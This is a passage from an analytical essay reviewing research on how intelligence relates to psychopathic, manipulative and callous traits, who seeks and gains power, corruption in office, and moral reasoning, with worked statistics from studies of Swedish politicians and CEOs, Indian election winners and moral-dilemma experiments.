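An overall psychopathy score combines traits that may relate to intelligence in different ways. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, found a correlation of -0.07 between intelligence and overall psychopathy, then looked at the parts separately. The interpersonal part covers charm, lying and manipulation; the affective part covers callousness and lack of remorse; the lifestyle part covers impulsiveness and thrill-seeking; and the antisocial part covers rule-breaking. Some questionnaires also measure boldness, meaning social confidence and a lack of fear, although researchers disagree about whether it belongs to psychopathy.

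| Part | Full IQ | Verbal tests | Non-verbal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 0.14 | -0.03* | 0.05* |
| Affective | -0.16 | -0.18 | -0.12 |
| Lifestyle | -0.05* | -0.19 | -0.17 |
| Antisocial | -0.12* | -0.18 | -0.20 |
| Boldness | 0.15 | 0.06* | 0.05* |

*Not significantly different from zero.

In the first column, more intelligent people seem to be more manipulative but less callous. When Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues combined these two traits into one factor, the correlation with intelligence was 0.01, so a combined correlation near zero can hide two opposite ones.

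The evidence for a positive link with manipulation is weak, though. A full IQ score is roughly the sum of a verbal and a non-verbal score. If all the figures in the first row came from the same people, correlations of -0.03 and 0.05 with the two parts would imply a correlation of about 0.01 with the total. The 0.14 must therefore come largely from different studies, and it was only just significant. Michels found no link between ability and this part of psychopathy. The negative link with callousness is more convincing because it appears in all three columns, but it is also weak. At a correlation of -0.16, the more intelligent of two people is the more callous one about 45% of the time.

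The negative correlations for impulsiveness and rule-breaking are less surprising. A long criminal record raises a person's score on the checklist, so these correlations partly reflect offenders' lower average test scores.

### Samples that disagree

Individual studies sometimes support one hypothesis or the other. Christopher Kowalski and colleagues tested 128 Polish high school students and found that the more Machiavellian ones scored higher on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. They suspected that earlier researchers had missed this link because they relied on tests of acquired knowledge. According to Dolan, Kowalski was cautious about the result and noted that the students had above-average IQs.

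With 128 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be statistically significant. If the true value is 0.02, a study of this size can only get a significant positive result by overestimating it several times over. The team also tested three traits, which made it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance. Even if the correlation in this sample was as high as 0.30, adding these students to Michels's data on Machiavellianism would raise the average only from 0.02 to about 0.04.

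*Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) found a very different result in 701 people. Those with higher IQs were less narcissistic (r = -0.20) and less sadistic (r = -0.24), but no less Machiavellian (r = -0.02). The study measured sadism, the enjoyment of other people's pain, instead of psychopathy, so only its results for narcissism and Machiavellianism can be compared with the meta-analyses.

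Chance is unlikely to explain this result, because in a sample of 701, an observed correlation of -0.20 is compatible with true values from about -0.27 to -0.13. Something about the participants or the questionnaire probably affected the result, but Erceg and colleagues say they don't know what. Their result may well be correct for people like their participants, but the pooled result is a better estimate for people in general, since other samples have deviated from it in the other direction. Adding their data to Michels's data on narcissism, weighting each person equally, changes the average correlation from 0.02 to -0.02.

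### Agreeableness, compassion and honesty

Researchers have much more data on ordinary personality traits. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) pooled 272 studies with 162,636 people. Ability had a correlation of 0.00 with agreeableness and 0.02 with honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. The second result is particularly relevant because low honesty-humility seems to be much of what the three dark traits have in common.

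Intelligence had small and inconsistent correlations with narrower traits. Its correlation with compassion was 0.10 in one questionnaire and 0.01 in another. Its correlation with altruism was -0.07 in a third and -0.01 in a fourth. Since these scales are meant to measure similar things, the differences may come from the wording of the questions or from the people who answered them. Sincerity and fairness, the traits closest to the opposite of manipulation, had correlations of 0.00 and 0.01 with intelligence.

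*Meta-Analytic Relations Between Personality and Cognitive Ability* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) drew on data from more than two million people in over fifty countries. It found that cognitive ability had a weak positive link with compassion, a weak negative link with politeness, and little connection with agreeableness overall. The first two links needn't conflict, since a person can be compassionate without being polite. The result for compassion fits the psychopathy studies, in which abler people were slightly less callous.

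As with the dark triad, single studies can give quite different results. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* reports a correlation of -0.24 between ability and agreeableness. But its measure of agreeableness also drew on symptoms of hostility and paranoia, so it isn't the same trait that Anglim and colleagues studied.

As an exception within the larger data, people with higher scores were somewhat more agreeable (r = 0.12) in the 16 or so studies that used the Wechsler adult test, a long test that an examiner gives to one person at a time. This test may have measured intelligence well enough to detect a real link that shorter tests missed. But the result could also be chance, because Anglim and colleagues made many such comparisons and these studies include only about 3,000 people.

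### Could the questionnaires be wrong?

Manipulative people may not answer honestly when asked whether they are manipulative. If more intelligent people are slightly more exploitative but also better at spotting which answers look bad, self-reports could show no link between intelligence and exploitativeness even though one exists.

Job applicants provide a partial test because they have a strong reason to appear pleasant. If more intelligent people are better at faking, the correlation between intelligence and agreeableness should be higher when a job is at stake. Anglim and colleagues found a correlation of -0.02 in these high-stakes settings and 0.01 elsewhere, which shows no sign of this effect. People may be more tempted to fake answers about exploiting others than answers about being considerate, so this result doesn't fully rule out the effect in dark triad scores.

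The checklist depends less on honesty, because the rater can compare a prisoner's story with the files. A skilled liar might fool the interviewer, but would find it harder to explain away a record of past fraud and violence. Most of Michels's data on psychopathy come from the checklist, and the link with ability is still slight. In experiments, the trainee truck drivers lost real dollars when they returned money, and their decisions also had only weak links with ability.

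Errors in measuring ability could work in the opposite direction. Kowalski asks whether psychopathic people reason less well or put less effort into the test. A bored prisoner who gains nothing from a good score might well stop trying. Low effort would make psychopathic people look less able than they are, which could explain some or all of the small negative correlation.

The choice of samples may also have weakened the correlations, because prisons may hold few of the ablest psychopaths and universities contain few people of low ability. If this narrow range of ability halved the correlation with psychopathy, the true figure is around -0.15, which is still small. Michels also cites a study that corrected for restricted range and got much the same result. O'Boyle and colleagues excluded prisoners and still found correlations near zero, so prison samples can't be the main reason for the overall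 pattern.

### People who are both very able and very callous

A correlation of zero could also mask a curved relationship. If callousness were most common among people of very low and very high ability, the opposite trends might cancel out. Michels tested for a curve in the data from the 966 people and found that it explained almost nothing beyond what a straight line did. Anglim and colleagues found little sign of curved relationships between intelligence and ordinary personality traits.

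Neither result provides much evidence about the very top of the IQ range. The 966 people had an average IQ of 93 and a standard deviation of 13, so only about three of them would be expected to score above 130. That is too few to show whether exceptionally intelligent people are, for example, twice as likely as others to be callous.

Even if intelligence is independent of callous and manipulative traits, some people will be high on both. The chance of being in the top 2% on both would be 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. In a country with 50 million adults, that is 20,000 people. Highly callous and manipulative people would make up 2% of the most intelligent group, the same proportion as in the rest of the population.

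Small correlations matter more at these extremes than they do for a typical pair of people. If both traits follow a bell curve, the numbers are roughly as follows:

| Correlation between ability and the trait | People in the top 2% on both, per million adults |
|---|---|
| -0.16 (as for callousness) | 140 |
| -0.07 (as for psychopathy overall) | 260 |
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.14 (as for the interpersonal part) | 840 |

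With a correlation of -0.07, about a third fewer people are extreme on both traits than if the traits were uncorrelated. With the doubtful figure of 0.14, there would be twice as many. In the pooled data, the size of this group is uncertain by a factor of about six, depending on which part of psychopathy matters most. In every case, the group is a tiny fraction of the population but includes thousands of people in a large country.

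These counts don't show how much harm such people do, or whether they gain positions where they could do more. High ability might make a callous person more dangerous by improving their plans, or less dangerous by making them more aware of the risks. Michels notes that researchers haven't yet established whether callous people with high ability behave differently from other callous people, and a correlation between callousness and ability can't answer that, however large or small it is.

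## Who wants power, who gets it and what they do with it

Callous people can do more harm in a ministry or a boardroom than in a minor job, so it matters who reaches such positions. That depends partly on who wants them, but the traits that make people want power may be quite different from those that help them get it.

### Measuring the wish for power

Psychologists measure the power motive in two main ways. In the older one, a person looks at a few ambiguous pictures, such as two people working in a laboratory, and writes a short story about each. Trained coders count the passages in which a character tries to influence, impress or control somebody. The idea is that stories reveal wishes people don't notice or wouldn't admit. But longer stories can contain more of these passages, so fluent writers score higher unless researchers correct for length. Fluent writers also tend to do well on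 ability tests, so uncorrected scores could show a link between ability and the power motive where none exists.

The other way is to ask people directly, for example about how much they would like to be in charge. Their answers agree only weakly with their stories, so the two methods probably measure different things.

The stories do predict some careers. David McClelland and Richard Boyatzis (1982) compared stories that managers at the telephone company AT&T had written early on with their rank up to 16 years later. Managers rose further if their stories combined a fairly strong power motive with little interest in close friendships and signs of self-restraint, which the researchers measured by counting the word "not". This held in non-technical jobs, but the pattern made no clear difference among engineers.

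Leadership researchers mostly use a questionnaire on motivation to lead, which Kim-Yin Chan and Fritz Drasgow published in 2001. It measures whether people enjoy leading, whether they feel a duty to lead when asked, and whether they would lead without first working out what they would gain. Only the enjoyment questions measure something close to the power motive, so a person who dislikes having authority but feels bound to accept it can still score high overall.

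Chan and Drasgow also had ability scores for their participants, who were Singaporean soldiers and students in Singapore and the United States, and found little link between ability and motivation to lead. If that is right, it limits how much this motivation could explain why able people become leaders. Galvin, Badura and colleagues (2019), in *Motivation to lead*, pooled the research on the motivation and treated it as a step between stable traits, such as extraversion, and actual leadership. Suppose ability correlates with the motivation at 0.05 and the motivation correlates with becoming a leader at 0.3. This route would then contribute only 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 to the correlation between ability and leadership. Any larger link would have to come from what able people can do, or from how others see them.

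People also want power for different reasons. Joris Lammers and colleagues (2016) reported nine studies that separated influence over others from autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's control. The desire for power was linked to autonomy. Participants who gained autonomy wanted power less afterwards, while gaining influence did not have that effect. This fits the view of the LessWrong commenter in the first section that people mostly pursue position as a means to something else.

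### Fear and respect as routes to rank

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguish two ways of gaining rank in a group. One is dominance, where others defer out of fear, as they might to a playground bully. The other is prestige, where others defer freely because they admire a person's skill and want to learn from it, as they might with a respected surgeon.

People can gain influence in a group through either dominance or prestige, at least in the short term. Joey Cheng and colleagues (2013) asked groups of strangers to rank the items they would need after a crash landing on the moon. Each person first made a private ranking, and the researchers measured influence by how closely the group's final list resembled it. Members whom the others rated as either dominant or prestigious had more influence than average. The group liked the prestigious members but not the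 dominant ones.

Ability should help people gain rank through prestige more than through threats, since prestige depends on having a skill that others value. So the link between ability and rank may be stronger in a laboratory or a law firm than in a prison wing, where threats work. We can learn little about groups ruled by fear from an average over many workplaces and student groups.

### Tested ability and becoming a leader

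In 1986, psychologists reanalysed early studies of leadership and found that intelligence correlated at about 0.5 with being seen as a leader, after corrections for imperfect data. At that value, the more intelligent of two people would be seen as more leader-like about two thirds of the time. Earlier reviews had concluded that no trait consistently separated leaders from other people. The psychologists argued that textbooks had misread this research by citing it as evidence about who leads well, when most of the studies examined whom a group without a formal leader came to regard as one.

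Later evidence lowered the figure considerably. Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies (2004) pooled 151 samples, covering both who emerged as a leader and how well people led. The average correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.21 after they corrected for random measurement error, and 0.27 after they also corrected for range restriction. The raw correlation is lower. For example, if the ability tests have a reliability of 0.9 and the leadership measures 0.7, a corrected correlation of 0.21 corresponds to a raw one of 0.21 × √(0.9 × 0.7), or about 0.17.

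Correcting for range restriction raises the estimated correlation between IQ and leadership by more than a quarter. A university, an army or an employer has usually selected the people in a leadership study, so their IQs vary less than the public's. Suppose their IQs have a standard deviation of 11.5 instead of 15, and the correlation between IQ and leadership among them is 0.21. If leadership is measured on a scale with a standard deviation of 1 in this sample, each extra IQ point goes with 0.21/11.5 = 0.0183 more leadership. IQ accounts for 0.21² = 0.044 of the variance in leadership (the standard deviation squared), which leaves 0.956 for everything else.

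This estimate for the whole population assumes that an extra IQ point predicts the same increase in leadership, 0.0183, and that the variance from everything else is still 0.956. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so the part of leadership it predicts has a standard deviation of 0.0183 × 15 = 0.274, or a variance of 0.075. The total variance is 0.075 + 0.956 = 1.031, which gives a standard deviation of 1.015 and a correlation of 0.274/1.015 = 0.27.

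The answer depends on how much narrower the sample is:

| Spread of IQ in the sample, compared with the public | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 86% | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 77% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 67% | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The increase from 0.21 to 0.27 implies a typical spread of about 77%. Many studies don't report the spread, so a meta-analysis has to estimate it. The correction also assumes a straight-line relationship, so it could mislead if ability stopped helping above a certain level.

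The 0.27 figure is more relevant to who among the general public becomes a leader, and it means that the more able of two people comes out ahead about 59% of the time. The 0.21 figure fits better when two colleagues compete for a promotion, where the more able one comes out ahead 57% of the time.

### Seeming intelligent

Judge and colleagues found a stronger link between intelligence and leadership when other people rated a leader's intelligence than when the leader took a test. Raters may notice useful abilities that a test misses. They may also assume that anyone in charge is clever.

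*Are leaders smarter or do they just seem that way?* examines 347 business students in an assessment centre, a set of exercises that employers use to judge candidates. The researchers proposed that ability leads to leadership in small groups because it makes people look competent to the others, and their data fitted this model well. If the model is right, tested ability helps only through the impression it makes, so anyone who can make the same impression without the ability should do about as well.

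Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff (2009) had small groups of strangers solve maths problems together. Members with dominant personalities gained more influence, and their groupmates rated them as more competent, even after the researchers accounted for their actual maths ability. The dominant members mainly spoke up sooner and more often. On 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anyone proposed.

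Students who work together for an hour have little evidence of each other's ability. Colleagues who work together for years see whose answers turn out to be right, so real ability may matter more.

### Whether a leader can be too clever

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that people who are much abler than their group lose influence over it. In one version of the theory, leaders can persuade members who are less able than they are, but only if the gap is no more than about one standard deviation. Members further below can't follow the argument. Members who are abler than the leader are potential critics. Influence is then the share of the group who follow the leader minus the share who criticise:

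| Leader's IQ above the group's average | Members who follow | Members who criticise | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 34% | 50% | -16 |
| 15 points | 34% | 16% | +18 |
| 18 points | 31% | 12% | +19 |
| 30 points | 14% | 2% | +11 |
| 45 points | 2% | 0.1% | +2 |

If the group's ability follows a bell curve, the best gap between the leader and the group's average is 0.5 + ln 2 standard deviations, or about 1.2 (18 IQ points). The ideal leader of a physics institute would therefore be much cleverer than the ideal leader of a street gang.

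In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) tested this on mid-level managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. About eight subordinates, peers and bosses rated each of 379 managers, and intelligence scores were available for 171 of the managers. The researchers assumed that the subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, so the theory predicted that managers with an IQ of about 124 would get the best ratings. Ratings actually peaked at about 120, and chance could explain the difference. They rose steeply with IQ among managers of fairly ordinary intelligence and fell among those with IQs of 128 or more.

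The evidence for the fall is weaker than for the rise. These managers had an average IQ of 111 and a standard deviation of about 12, so probably only about 14 of the 171 scored above 128. The researchers also fitted a symmetrical curve, which has to turn down somewhere. In a sample this small, ratings that levelled off at high IQs could produce much the same curve.

The ratings also measure how leaders seem to the people around them. Antonakis and colleagues stress that a very able manager may get good results but come across as remote. They note that the brightest American presidents won office by the narrowest margins. Since everyone in the sample was already a manager, the study can't show whether very clever people are less likely to become one. The researchers expect the best IQ to be much higher for chief executives, whose work is more about tasks and less about keeping a team happy.

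### Politicians in Sweden

Scores on the Swedish enlistment tests, which are related to who commits crimes and who gives to charity, are also related to who gains office. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 with lists of everyone who had stood for a municipal council or the national parliament.

| Group | Average score (1 to 9) | IQ points above the average man | Share of men below that score |
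|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.1 | 0 | 50% |
| Candidates not elected to a council | 5.6 | 4 | 60% |
| Councillors | 6.0 | 7 | 68% |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 10 | 75% |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 13 | 80% |

The conversions in the last two columns assume a bell curve. Average ability rises at every step, but the groups overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen member of parliament would outscore a randomly chosen man about 72% of the time. Several professions with much less political power score higher. In one comparison of occupations, members of parliament averaged 6.4, lawyers and judges 6.8, academic economists 7.0 and doctors 7.4.

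Nearly a third of the gap in ability between ordinary men and members of parliament already exists among people who stood for a council and lost. Able people may therefore be slightly more willing to stand for office, although local parties also choose whom to put on the list. The rest of the gap appears later, as parties give their abler candidates better places on the ballot and promote them to higher posts.

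Pay seems to affect who is willing to stand for office. Most councillors keep their ordinary jobs and receive only a fee for meetings, but mayors work full time for a salary. Where that salary was one standard deviation higher relative to local earnings, the people at the top of the party lists scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the ability test. But parties with no prospect of ever appointing the mayor had rank-and-file councillors just as able as those of other parties. Many able people evidently stand for office with little hope of money or high position, which suggests they don't want power mainly for what it brings.

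Rich families could produce the same pattern by passing on both high test scores and political connections, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own siblings. Brothers' test scores correlate at about 0.49. If parties chose people purely for their own ability, the gap in ability between councillors and their siblings would therefore be about 51% as large as the gap between councillors and the public. If family connections mattered most, the figure would be lower. It was 70%, which is strong evidence against family privilege. The politicians' fathers also had incomes spread across almost the whole Swedish range.

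Sweden may be unusually good at choosing able politicians. Its parties control the ballot, candidates need almost no money of their own, and the country has been a stable democracy for a century. Ability may matter less, or in a different way, where office goes to generals or to the heirs of a ruling family. The enlistment scores also cover only men. A measure based on earnings suggests that Swedish women in politics stand out from other women at least as much as the men do from other men.

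### Chief executives in Sweden

The same test scores are available for people who run companies. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, covers 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company, with assets of more than $1.3 billion, had scored higher in ability at age 18 than 83% of men, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. Fewer than one in five of the chief executives of large companies were in the top 5%.

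Chief executives stood out more in an interview with an army psychologist, where the median large-company chief executive had done better than 92% of men. The psychologist gave higher marks to conscripts who were outgoing, persistent, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility, so the score partly measures the wish to lead, or at least readiness to lead. In predicting who became a chief executive, the interview carried 58% of the weight, ability 31% and height 12%. By these weights, an extra centimetre of height counted about as much as an extra IQ point.

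The median large-company chief executive was in the top 17% for ability, so half of these executives came from that group. Men in that group were about five times as likely as other men to run a large company. Their chance was still only roughly 1 in 3,000, because there were only about 150 such jobs. Ability may be close to a requirement for this kind of power, but it does not predict well who will get it.

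One explanation is that many of the ablest people don't want the job. Samuli Knüpfer suggested this to Science Norway, citing the pressure and uncertainty that come with the pay. But that can't be the only reason. About 18,000 men who already worked as managers had a better combination of ability, interview score and height than the median large-company chief executive. That is more than 100 times the number of men who ran large companies. Some surely preferred a quieter life, but most had chosen a career with that job at the top. Luck, connections and traits that the army didn't measure must explain much of the rest.

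Family ownership is another route to power, and founders and heirs don't have to impress an appointments committee. Adams and colleagues found that chief executives who had founded or inherited a family company scored about half a standard deviation lower in ability than those who ran companies without a controlling family. The gap was similar after adjusting for company size. Founders scored only slightly higher than heirs.

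Chief executives who ran larger companies or earned more tended to have higher ability, and the relationship was close to linear. This doesn't support the idea that high ability becomes a handicap at the top, and it fits what Antonakis and colleagues expected for such jobs. But the relationship was weak. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as ordinary men, and the three traits together accounted for only about a tenth of that premium.

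### Whether callous people rise

The belief that psychopaths are common in boardrooms owes much to one small study. In 2010, Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare rated 203 managers and executives whom seven companies had picked for development programmes. Eight, or 4%, scored 30 or more on the Psychopathy Checklist, a much higher rate than in the general population. With so few cases, the true rate among such managers could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The participants also weren't a random sample of managers, let alone of chief executives.

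*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) pooled 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to emerge as leaders and slightly less effective once they led. They were clearly worse at transformational leadership, an inspiring and considerate style. Men with these tendencies had a small advantage in becoming leaders, while women with them had none and also got worse ratings as leaders. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms attribute this to a double standard, in which people excuse ruthlessness in men and punish it in women. That is plausible, but the pooled data show only that the results differ by gender.

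A slight advantage could still matter in a hierarchy with many levels. If psychopathic people were 10% more likely than others to win each of five promotions in a row, they would be 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.6 times as common at the top as at the bottom. This assumes the advantage lasts. If their weaker performance began to count against them after the second promotion, they would be less likely than others to win the later ones, and their share would fall again. Research on emergence mostly covers early steps, when people have known each other only briefly, so we can't tell from it which happens.

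The evidence suggests that narcissists' advantage in becoming leaders fades over time. One questionnaire for narcissism includes the statement "If I were in charge I could get this country moving again." *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) found that narcissists were more likely to emerge as leaders, but that only they rated themselves as more effective than other leaders; their bosses, peers and subordinates did not. In one experiment described in the paper, groups met over several weeks. Members described the narcissists among them as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but as hostile, arrogant and cold by the last.

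Narcissists' early advantage also seems to have little to do with selfishness. When Grijalva and colleagues controlled for extraversion, narcissism no longer predicted who emerged as a leader. Narcissists tend to be talkative and assertive, and groups choose people with those traits whether or not they are narcissists. A 2002 meta-analysis of 73 samples likewise found that, of the five main personality traits, extraversion had the strongest link with leadership (r = 0.31) and agreeableness the weakest (r = 0.08). The link with agreeableness was slightly positive, so disagreeable people had no advantage on average.

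Most of these studies measure personality and rank at about the same time, and power may change how people behave or answer questionnaires. In two studies published in 2020, Cameron Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by using personality tests that people had taken as students, before their careers began, and finding out how much power the same people had at work about 14 years later. In the second study, co-workers also rated each person's place in the hierarchy. Those who had been selfish, combative and manipulative had gained neither more nor less power than the rest. Extraverts had gained more.

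Anderson and colleagues think disagreeableness had two effects on power that cancelled out. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which helped them gain power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which lost them allies. They could have an advantage in an organisation where allies matter less, though the researchers found no sign that a more cut-throat workplace culture favoured disagreeable people.

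Disagreeable people seem to reach the top about as often as anyone else, which means organisations do little to keep them out. Choosing leaders for their intelligence would not screen out callous or manipulative people either, because those traits are almost unrelated to ability.

### Conduct in office

Politicians who enrich themselves in office may have been greedy all along, or they may have changed once they had the chance. Comparing leaders with ordinary people can't separate these explanations. Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig (2014) compared winners of Indian elections with the runners-up, who had also wanted the office and nearly won it. Indian law has required candidates to declare their assets since 2003, so the researchers could measure changes in the wealth of candidates who stood in two consecutive elections.

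The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points faster a year than those of the runners-up. If a runner-up's assets grew by 10% a year and a winner's by 14%, 10 million rupees would become 16.1 million for the runner-up and 19.3 million for the winner over a five-year term. The advantage came from politicians who became ministers, whose assets grew 13 to 29 points faster. A minister whose assets grew 20 points faster than the runner-up's, or 30% a year, would end the term with 37.1 million.

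The result also held in very close elections, where chance largely decides who wins, so winning office probably causes winners' wealth to grow faster on average. Prime ministers don't choose ministers by chance, so some of the extra growth in ministers' wealth may come from their being unusually well connected or good with money. The figures also depend on what candidates declare, and if ministers hide more of their wealth than runners-up do, the true gap is larger. Some of the gain may be legal, for example from better information about where the government will build a road.

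Experimenters can give people power at random, which makes it easier to tell whether power itself changes behavior. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had participants lead small groups and decide how much real money everyone received. Leaders could choose an option that was good for the group, or one that paid them more but left the group as a whole with less. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders chose selfishly more often when they had more followers and when they had more freedom in how to divide the money. Leaders of larger groups may have had more to take, so the result may partly reflect greater temptation rather than a change in their character.

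In a second study, with 240 participants, researchers followed leaders over repeated decisions. Those who had scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but they too became more corrupt as they continued to use their power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone. If this holds outside the laboratory, a good record before taking office is only limited evidence of how someone will behave in office.

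Much of the other laboratory work on power is less reliable, because researchers usually tried to make people feel powerful without giving them any power. In the best-known case, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap (2010) had 42 people hold either expansive or hunched poses for two minutes. They reported that the expansive poses raised testosterone and made people more willing to gamble. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people, who said they felt more powerful but showed no change in hormones or risk-taking. Another common method is to ask people to write about a time they had power over somebody. A well-known finding from this method was that feeling powerful makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view, but a large replication project in 2016 found no such effect. These failures don't affect Bendahan's experiments, where leaders controlled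 real money, but those experiments come from a single team and should also be replicated.

Higher ability may well make leaders better at their jobs. Antonakis and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.55 between estimates of American presidents' intelligence and historians' ratings of their performance. With only about 41 presidents, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. No president took an IQ test for these estimates, and people who admire a president may rate him higher on both intelligence and performance. Adams and colleagues studied Swedish chief executives who had moved from one company to another and found that their ability at 18 explained very little about how they ran either company.

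Neither competence nor management style shows whether a leader is honest, and there seems to be no good study of whether ability makes power more or less corrupting. Bendahan and colleagues focused on honesty and hormones, and the Indian declarations don't include test scores. An able minister might see more clearly that a scandal would end a promising career, or might be better at hiding the money. To find out, researchers would need ability scores from before people took office and a record of what they did in office. Sweden has the scores for its male politicians, but finding out who abused their position would be harder.

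## Moral reasoning and moral behaviour

A capable minister who fully understands why bribery is wrong may still take a bribe. The online essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that intelligence leads to true beliefs, including moral ones, and that believing something is wrong is a strong motive for not doing it. One commenter replied that neither claim seems to hold for all humans. Psychologists have tested the two claims separately by measuring how well people reason about moral questions, which moral views they hold and how they behave.

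### Kohlberg's stages and the Defining Issues Test

From the 1950s, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg presented boys with moral dilemmas and asked them to explain their answers. In the best-known dilemma, the wife of a man called Heinz is dying of cancer. A medicine might save her, but the druggist charges $2,000 for it, ten times what it costs to make. Heinz can raise only half of that, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay later. The boys had to decide whether Heinz should steal the drug.

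Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave, not whether they said yes or no, and arranged the reasons in six stages:

| Stage | What matters most | A reason someone might give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | Heinz would go to prison |
| 2 | Self-interest and fair exchange | His wife would do the same for him |
| 3 | Being good in the eyes of others | A loving husband would steal it |
| 4 | Law and social order | Society can't work if desperate people steal |
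| 5 | Rights that everyone could agree on | No fair law would put property before life |
| 6 | Universal principles | He should do it even for a stranger |

Children usually move up the stages as they grow older. Few adults reason mainly at stage 5, and Kohlberg eventually dropped stage 6 from the scoring manual because hardly anyone clearly reached it. The order of the stages is partly a philosophical judgement, since a thoughtful person might believe respect for the law should take priority.

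In the 1970s James Rest turned Kohlberg's interview into a written questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. People read six stories, including the one about Heinz. For each story they rate the importance of 12 considerations and rank the top four, which earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The main score is the percentage of points that go to considerations from stages 5 and 6. For example, someone who ranks such considerations first and third in every story gives them 6 of every 10 points and scores 60. Adults average about 40. The list also includes some meaningless statements, to catch people who choose whatever sounds impressive.

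People taking the Defining Issues Test only have to recognise a sophisticated reason, which may be largely a matter of reading well. *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability* (Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow, 1995) reports that adolescents in the top 0.5% for intellectual ability outscored both their average peers and college freshmen four or five years older. Their verbal ability seemed to account for the advantage, and the results did not support the idea that the test measures something distinct from it.

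Stephen Thoma, Rest and colleagues replied in 1999 that the Defining Issues Test still predicted other outcomes after they allowed for verbal ability. Rest had earlier reported correlations of about 0.2 to 0.5 between the test and various measures of ability. Even a correlation of 0.5 is too low for the test and the ability measures to be measuring the same thing. If the Defining Issues Test has a reliability of 0.8 and the ability test 0.9, the correlation without random error would be 0.5/√(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.59. Ability would then account for 0.59², or 35%, of the stable differences between people's scores on the Defining Issues Test.

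The rest may partly reflect political outlook rather than skill at moral reasoning. In 1983, Nicholas Emler and colleagues asked students to retake the test, answering as a left-wing radical would. Conservative students scored considerably higher the second time, although they could hardly have become better at moral reasoning in between. They apparently already knew the higher-stage arguments but didn't find them persuasive. A high score therefore reflects verbal ability, political outlook and probably some real skill at moral reasoning.

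### Sacrificing one person to save several

Other researchers study the moral conclusions people reach. In a sacrificial dilemma, a person must decide whether to harm someone to prevent greater harm, for example by pushing a man in front of a runaway train to save five others. Accepting the sacrifice is called the "utilitarian" answer, because utilitarians judge actions by how much good they do overall. According to an influential theory by Joshua Greene, people reject the sacrifice because of an automatic emotional reaction, and accept it when they deliberately weigh the harms and benefits. If this is right, more reflective people should accept it more often.

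The evidence that more reflective people make more utilitarian choices is mixed. *Bright mind, moral mind?*, by Bostyn, De keersmaecker and colleagues, lists four correlations between utilitarian choices and scores on the cognitive reflection test, which includes the bat-and-ball question: 0.39 among 41 people, 0.15 among 269, 0.00 among 246 and 0.08 among 316. The average, weighted by sample size, is only about 0.09.

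These dilemmas also have a basic flaw, because a person may push the man out of concern for the other five or because pushing people doesn't bother them much. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) separated these motives with process dissociation, which adds a second version of each dilemma in which the harm achieves little. For instance, one version involves experimenting on animals to find a life-saving drug, and the other involves experimenting on them to make a cosmetic for smooth skin. Someone who cares only about outcomes will reject the harm in the second version but not the first, while someone who hates causing harm will reject both.

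The method calculates two scores:

- concern for outcomes = share of low-benefit harms rejected − share of high-benefit harms rejected
- aversion to harm = share of high-benefit harms rejected / (1 − concern for outcomes)

Suppose two people each accept half of the high-benefit sacrifices:

| Person | High-benefit harms rejected | Low-benefit harms rejected | Concern for outcomes | Aversion to harm |
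|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The usual dilemmas can't distinguish these two people, but B is willing to hurt others for very little.

Patil and colleagues used this method in five studies with 2,125 people. Those who reasoned better, or who liked to think things through, showed more concern for outcomes on average but no less aversion to harm. The link between reasoning and concern for outcomes was significant for only some measures of reasoning. In other research using the same method, people with callous or manipulative traits showed less aversion to harm but no more concern for outcomes. Reflective people and callous people can therefore give the same answer for different reasons.

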